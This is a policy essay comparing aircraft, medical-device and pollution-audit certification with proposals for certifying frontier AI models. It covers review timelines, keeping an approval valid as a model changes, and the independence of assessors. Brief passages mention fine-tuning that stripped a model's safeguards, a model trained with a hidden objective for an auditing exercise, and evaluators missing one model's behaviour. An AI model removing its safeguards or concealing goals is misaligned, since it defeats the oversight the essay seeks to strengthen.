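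It can also be hard to tell what a change affects. The MAX's larger engines altered its handling, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more power without fully reassessing what would happen if a sensor failed. False sensor readings set off MCAS in both MAX crashes, which killed 346 people.

Congress ordered a review of the rule in 2020. An FAA advisory committee, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, started work in 2024. Its *Addendum to Final Report* (July 2026) made 28 recommendations, about half of them on definitions. The committee rewrote one of its earlier definitions after a group of international authorities warned that it might reduce the number of changes that count as significant.

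### Years for aircraft, months for models

The table gives the time from first flight to approval for several recent aircraft. It leaves out the years of design work before the first flight.

| Aircraft | First flight | FAA approval | Years between | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX 8 | January 2016 | March 2017 | 1.1 | In service |
| Gulfstream G800 | June 2022 | April 2025 | 2.8 | In service |
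| Gulfstream G700 | February 2020 | March 2024 | 4.1 | In service |
| Boeing 737 MAX 10 | June 2021 | October 2026 | 5.3 | Deliveries due to begin in 2027 |
| Boeing 737 MAX 7 | March 2018 | August 2026 | 8.4 | First delivery possible on 14 December |
| Boeing 777X | January 2020 | None yet | 6.9 so far | Delayed again |

*Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that the MAX 7 should start carrying passengers next spring. Airlines had expected the MAX 10 in 2020 or 2021. *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10* (Vasile, 2026) attributes the delay to the two crashes, an overhaul of the FAA's certification system and a problem with the engine's anti-icing system. Boeing (2026) reports nearly 1,000 test flights in the programme and an improved system for measuring the wing's angle to the airflow, the reading that misled MCAS. For the 777X, *Boeing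 meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X* attributes the latest delay to engines still awaiting approval, and Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* predicts another delay.

These durations are a poor measure of how long a review takes because they include time the manufacturers spent fixing their aircraft. The fastest approval in the table preceded the crashes.

Some of the delay seems to come from repeating work. Gulfstream planned five jets with similar cockpits and controls and has certified four. Its president, Mark Burns, complains in AIN's *Gulfstream’s Mark Burns Pushes for Evolving Aircraft Certification Process* (2026) that the first three each felt like starting over. The fourth, the G800, went better because the FAA concentrated on the riskiest issues. Burns has an obvious interest in lighter checks, but the table is consistent with his account.

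AI models arrive much faster. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By November 2026, Anthropic had also released Opus 4.7, 5 and 5.5, for a total of four successors in about a year. If each had needed a year-long review, Anthropic would have had about four Opus models under review at any time.

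### What a hundredfold increase means

The evaluation organisation METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

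At one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of tasks the best models can complete would double about 6.7 times during a two-year review, growing roughly a hundredfold (2^6.7). Starting from 27 hours, it would reach about 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. The table also uses the slower trend that METR found for 2019 to 2025, a doubling about every seven months.

| Length of review | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
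|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 100 times | 11 times |

The two-year result is very sensitive to the doubling time. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's trend in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. But a 10% error in either direction in the 3.6 months would change the hundredfold increase to 67-fold or 170-fold. Nobody knows whether the trend will last two years, either.

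The individual horizon estimates are less certain than the trend. Cotra reports a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide partly because the model could do nearly all of the test's tasks. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the others would take.

An AI system that can complete tasks a hundred times longer is not a hundred times more capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

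Real work also differs from METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used benchmark scores to estimate the length of task that models should complete 80% of the time. The estimate was 33 times longer than the length OpenAI had recorded for the same models on its own research work. Some of those real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Models are also weak at judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

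How the gap in reliability affects safety depends on the use. A triage tool that was right half the time would be useless, but the same success rate would be enough for an attacker who could try again, since five independent attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success.

The growth also happens at the frontier. A model under review becomes no more capable in two years if its developer leaves it alone, but by then hardly anyone would want it. Airlines waited years for the MAX 7 because rival airliners had not improved a hundredfold in the meantime. A two-year review of every frontier model would work almost like a ban, and would give developers a strong reason to use new models internally or release them in another country.

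The tests would also become outdated. A test that separated safe models from dangerous ones at the start of the review might be too easy for every new model by the end. A certifier would have to replace its tests about as often as developers replace their models, which would leave little time to check whether the tests work.

None of this rules out a review of a few weeks or months. Computers can run many tests in days, although laboratory experiments with novices take longer. The existing proposals mostly assume short reviews, and OpenAI's would let a developer release a model if the government missed the review deadline. On METR's trend, a three-month review would delay a developer by less than one doubling.

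### Keeping an approval valid

A shorter review doesn't settle what happens when the approved system changes. How well each of the four main remedies works depends on who controls the system.

| Remedy | Model on the developer's servers | Published weights | Product whose tools and prompts change daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the approved version | Works, with an exception for urgent repairs | Identifies the original file but can't stop people altering copies | Fixes only the model |
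| Approve a range of changes in advance | Works for small updates with agreed tests | Binds only companies that a regulator can reach | Works best, if the range limits what the system may do |
| Put an expiry date on the certificate | Works, but may retire a safe model | Can bind a hospital, but not an anonymous user | Too slow alone |
| Monitor, with power to withdraw | Works if the harm is reversible | Can stop new official downloads, but copies remain | Works if somebody keeps good records |

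An inspector can easily check that an approved model on a developer's own servers has stayed frozen. The inspector computes a short code from the file of weights and compares it with the code of the approved version. The codes will almost certainly differ if even one weight has changed. But a strict freeze would block repairs, which aviation rules require. If the FAA issues an airworthiness directive and finds that the design must change, the manufacturer has to submit a correction for approval and then make the details available to every operator. An AI developer that discovered a new way to bypass its safeguards might need to install a filter the same day and have it examined afterwards.

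Approving changes in advance, as the FDA does with its change control plans, would let a developer make routine updates without a new review each time. But it is difficult to know which updates are routine. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. This took very little training, but it would have been a major change under a definition based on effects, like the FAA's.

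Small changes can also add up, as they did in aircraft. Suppose attackers get past a model's safeguards in 1% of attempts, and each update raises that rate by a fifth. In a test of 1,000 attempts, the first update would raise the expected number of successes from 10 to 12, a difference an examiner couldn't distinguish from chance. After ten updates, it would be 62. The certifier should therefore compare each version with both its immediate predecessor and the last version that had a full review. The FAA already considers earlier design changes when it decides whether a new one is significant.

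An expiry date on a model's certificate would force a new review even if the developer changed nothing. This could be useful because attackers learn new techniques and other people build better tools for the same model. Aircraft type certificates normally have no expiry date, so this would be stricter than aviation. But if an old, well-understood model lost its certificate because nobody had time to renew it, its users might move to a more capable model with a shorter track record. A discovery that undermined the original findings would be a better reason for a new review than the passage of time.

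Monitoring can catch problems nobody predicted, and a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours. But sudden withdrawal can also be dangerous. A hospital that relied on the model for triage would need another way to rank its patients the same day, so approval of the triage tool should require a tested fallback.

Once a model's weights are published, every later remedy is weak, so the review before release should cover what the model can do after an outsider has tried to remove its safeguards. If the model is too dangerous in that state, no plan for later updates will make up for releasing it.

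Products that change daily need a different kind of limit. The company that runs the invoice agent may rewrite its instructions every morning, and no assessor could review each version. An approval could instead limit what the agent can do. The company could change the instructions or switch to another approved model, as long as every payment still went through the small program with the $10,000 daily limit and the new version passed automated tests with forged invoices. If someone connected the agent to the bank's website, the approval should lapse until an assessor had examined the connection, even if the model had not changed.

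## Whether certifiers can be kept independent

The person who judges whether the tests and safeguards are good enough often depends on the applicant for information and sometimes for a salary. Certification has failed badly both in aviation, where regulators let manufacturers' employees do much of the judging, and in the European medical device industry, where manufacturers choose and pay their certifiers.

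### Boeing's delegates and MCAS

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people in industry. At Boeing, a unit of employees decides on the agency's behalf whether designs meet the rules. The unit had 1,500 people and the FAA office overseeing it had 47, according to *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021). By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the 737 MAX's certification, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The delegated work included the plans covering MCAS, the software that could push the aircraft's nose down.

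House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, traces how MCAS developed:

- In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic".
- In June 2013 employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the FAA's delegates agreed.
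- In 2015 a delegate asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the wing's angle to the airflow.
- In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail's stabiliser at low speed. Hours later the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign.
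- In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, a delegate raised concerns about faulty sensor readings. Colleagues discounted them.

Boeing had a strong reason to avoid extra pilot training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator sessions, and those discounts could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

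Boeing's hazard assessment allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator NTSB, explains that Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, so the ban on catastrophic single failures didn't apply. Boeing based the classification partly on simulator tests that reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the stall warning or the conflicting speed and altitude readings that a faulty sensor would also cause.

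Boeing also assumed that pilots would react quickly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, traces this assumption to FAA guidance that often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, so a pilot who responded within four seconds would face a movement of just over one degree, which is easy to overcome. If the pilot took ten seconds, the stabiliser would move 2.7 degrees.

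The official accounts differ on whether Boeing reassessed the hazard after the 2016 redesign. The NTSB reports that pilots tried the new version in a simulator and that the classification stayed the same. The House staff found that Boeing did not re-evaluate the system or analyse the effects of single and multiple failures. Both could be true, because a simulator session can confirm an old classification without anyone examining what might trigger the fault.

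Courthouse News reports that FAA flight-test staff knew about the redesign of MCAS, but certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the Inspector General they did not. The FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, and Boeing hadn't listed MCAS as one.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX set off MCAS more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told pilots how to respond and let the fleet keep flying. That December it estimated that the fleet would have about 15 accidents over its life if Boeing didn't correct the software, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. The agency first reviewed MCAS in detail in January 2019. On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded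 the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

### Bad delegation or bad rules?

Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation is not unsafe in itself if the regulator stays involved. Many people blame the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing certifying itself, though the Department of Transportation Inspector General's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process.

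Part of the failure was therefore in the specification. The international team found no studies supporting the FAA's guidance on reaction times, and research on airline pilots had found much slower responses than the guidance assumed. An examiner with no tie to Boeing could have applied the same guidance and passed the same aircraft. AI evaluators would face a similar problem if their honest tests missed the real danger, as Anthropic's own checks missed the behaviour of Mythos 5.

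Delegation also failed. At least four delegates knew about the 10-second test, and the House staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing wasn't legally required to share the result, but the result would have given an independent examiner good grounds to challenge the four-second assumption. Of the delegates who responded to a 2016 company survey, 39% said they perceived undue pressure.

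A separate fault shows that delegation can fail even when the specification is adequate. The approved design included an alert for when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. By August 2017 Boeing knew that the alert did not work on most of the fleet. A delegate accepted a plan to postpone the correction until 2020 instead of reporting that the aircraft didn't match its approved design. Boeing acknowledged the problem only after the Lion Air crash.

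### The 2020 reform and its results

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and the assumptions behind them, and may not interfere with delegates. The FAA approves each delegate's appointment and must check the assumptions about pilots before it delegates work on critical features. The law also protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems.

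The results so far are mixed. By June 2026 the Inspector General listed only two of the audit's 14 recommendations as open, including the one to update the rule on changed designs. FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, which the law required, found in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against delegates, but that managers could still affect delegates' pay and furlough ranking. Congress also weakened its own requirement on cockpit alerts by exempting the MAX 7 and MAX 10 in return for other safety improvements.

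In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because the factory had left out four bolts. A better design review would not have caught this production fault. Later that year the Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found those processes ineffective. The law has probably made it harder to hide another system like MCAS, but it hasn't solved the wider problem of overseeing a company that knows far more about its aircraft than the regulator does.

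### The breast implants that passed

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone in its approved design. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. The company had hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, as its notified body.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before inspectors arrived. The certifier checked the company's design documents and quality system but never tested an implant or examined the purchasing records, which might have shown that PIP was buying too little of the approved gel. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually many ruptures.

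TÜV Rheinland maintains that PIP deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law at the time did not generally require certifiers to make unannounced visits, test products or check business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. PIP's payments may have made the certifier less curious, but nobody has shown that they caused the failure. As with the MAX, part of the fault lay in rules that required too little of the certifier.

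The EU has since tightened those rules, though manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers. Certifiers must visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples, and joint teams from the European Commission and national authorities examine the certifiers. Many certifiers left the market or lost their status, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for older devices, partly because too few certifiers remained to do the work.

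### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors' independence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Gujarat required its more polluting factories to hire a private firm for a yearly audit. Each factory chose its auditor, negotiated the price and paid the auditor directly, so an auditor who reported high emissions could lose the client.

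The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 factories. About half kept the usual arrangement. For the other half, chosen at random, they changed several things at once:

1. The researchers assigned the auditors at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Engineers from technical institutes returned to some factories, without warning the auditor, and repeated the measurements. These were the back-checks.
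4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both arrangements in the same year and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from choosing more honest auditors.

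Emissions at the factories with the new arrangement fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, so the audits had changed what factories did as well as what auditors wrote. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator rarely punished small violations, so these factories were the most likely to be penalized after an honest report. In a related experiment with the same regulator, a large increase in government inspections barely reduced pollution.

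The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment without back-checks might have removed auditors' reason to lie without giving them a reason to work hard.

### Five developers instead of 473 factories

The strictest duties in the FRONTIER Act would apply to only about five companies. If each chose its own assessor, assessors would be under more pressure to please their clients than auditors were in Gujarat, where an auditor who lost one factory could find many others. An AI assessor with two clients would lose half its income if one left. The case against letting developers choose and pay their own assessors is therefore stronger for AI. Anthropic's framework suggests assigning assessors at random, and ARI's plan would pay them from a central fund.

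But a small market makes random assignment less effective. With three assessors, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting the same one as last year, and would soon know them all. An assessor's staff might go easy on a company they hoped to work for, even if they were assigned at random. Each assessor would also learn the secrets of several direct competitors, which would give developers a reason to resist giving assessors full access.

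Back-checks could work better for AI models than they did for factories in one respect, because a second team can repeat a test on an identical copy of the model. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so two auditors can honestly get different readings. The second team could also run its test without telling the first assessor, as long as the developer was required to keep the tested version. Back-checks are much less useful for judgments that a company's safety methods are adequate, since two experts can honestly disagree.

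A regulator could instead measure assessors' competence before any catastrophe by checking whether they find faults planted on purpose. Anthropic researchers ran a similar test in 2025, when they trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. One trial with four teams proves little about the value of access, but it shows how a regulator could run such a test.

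Gujarat also had a numerical limit for particulates and a regulator that could punish serious violations. Most of the AI proposals have no numerical limit, and several provide only weak enforcement, so honest reports might change developers' behaviour much less than they changed the factories'.

### Would the rules protect the public or the big companies?

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to Axios, he has also called Amodei's November 2026 plan regulatory capture, which means an industry bending regulation to serve its own interests. Sacks's accusation is that large developers want costly rules because small rivals couldn't afford them.

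Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If evaluations and reports cost $20 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company earning $5 billion and 40% for one earning $50 million. Europe's general privacy law, which applies to companies of almost every size, offers some evidence. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that soon after it took effect in 2018, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers. The market for those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated, and Google gained ground on its rivals.

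Supporters of AI rules reply that financial thresholds exempt small companies. Anthropic's framework would exempt them completely, and the FRONTIER Act would require the expensive assessments only of the largest developers. This is a good answer for today's start-ups, and the European evidence doesn't contradict it, since the European law had no comparable exemption.

Thresholds can discourage growth, though. French labour law adds many duties when a company reaches 50 employees, and economists have found that unusually many French companies have 49. The effect should be smaller in AI, because a company approaching $500 million in revenue can probably afford an evaluator and has much to gain from growing. A larger worry is that Congress could lower the thresholds after the industry's biggest companies have helped write the requirements.

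The exemption protects open models less. A university or a start-up may build on weights that a large company publishes. If that company stopped publishing them because it couldn't promise to withdraw a dangerous model, they would lose their supply even though no rule applied to them. Some of that loss could be justified if the weights were dangerous enough, but it would also leave more of the market to companies that sell access to closed models, which makes Sacks's concern harder to dismiss here.

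It's unclear from the companies' behaviour whether their motives are selfish. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, which is odd if strict rules reliably help large companies. By 2026 some large developers supported testing, after the evidence of danger had grown and they had built many of the required procedures.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint to Sacks's. He thinks Amodei's plan would let the industry regulate itself, using practices that Anthropic already follows. He also doubts that evaluators with desks inside the companies they evaluate would stay independent. If a developer pays new engineers $400,000 and an evaluator with the same skills earns a fifth of that, the evaluator will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron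 before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work, so Andersen risked losing both fees if it audited honestly. In 2002 Congress banned most such other work, created a body to inspect auditors, and made audit staff wait a year before taking senior financial jobs at a client. A waiting period for AI evaluators would partly answer Karpf, but it might also deter good people from becoming evaluators.

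### Which safeguards to combine

The available safeguards address different failures.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | A developer cutting off an evaluator's income | Evaluators may want jobs at the company, and the fund may be too small |
| Random assignment | A developer choosing the most lenient evaluator | With few evaluators, developers soon know them all |
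| Government testing | Dependence on the industry's money | Officials may lack staff or give in to pressure |
| Guaranteed access | A developer withholding tests and records | Evaluators may not know what to ask for |
| Protection for staff who speak to evaluators | Punishment of people who report a danger | Retaliation is hard to prove |

The last two would probably have helped most with the MAX. FAA engineers could have questioned the 10-second test without a different source of income, but they had to know it existed. A right to see all of Boeing's records might not have been enough, because they would have had to find one result among a huge number of documents, while somebody at Boeing could have pointed it out in a few minutes.

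The FRONTIER Act would guarantee access, but it omits the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft, so an employee could be fired for reporting a danger through the bill's confidential channel. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer on another team who reported one might not qualify.

Pooled funding and random assignment of assessors have the best experimental support, and they would cost little more than letting developers choose their own assessors. They should be combined with back-checks, as they were in Gujarat. A government team could repeat a random sample of the assessors' tests, which would take far fewer people than examining every model itself.

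Government testers also need protection from their own managers. House investigators described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing over the agency's own technical experts, including one about lightning protection on the 787. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. Officials who overrule their testers on an AI model could at least be required to publish the testers' findings alongside their own reasons.
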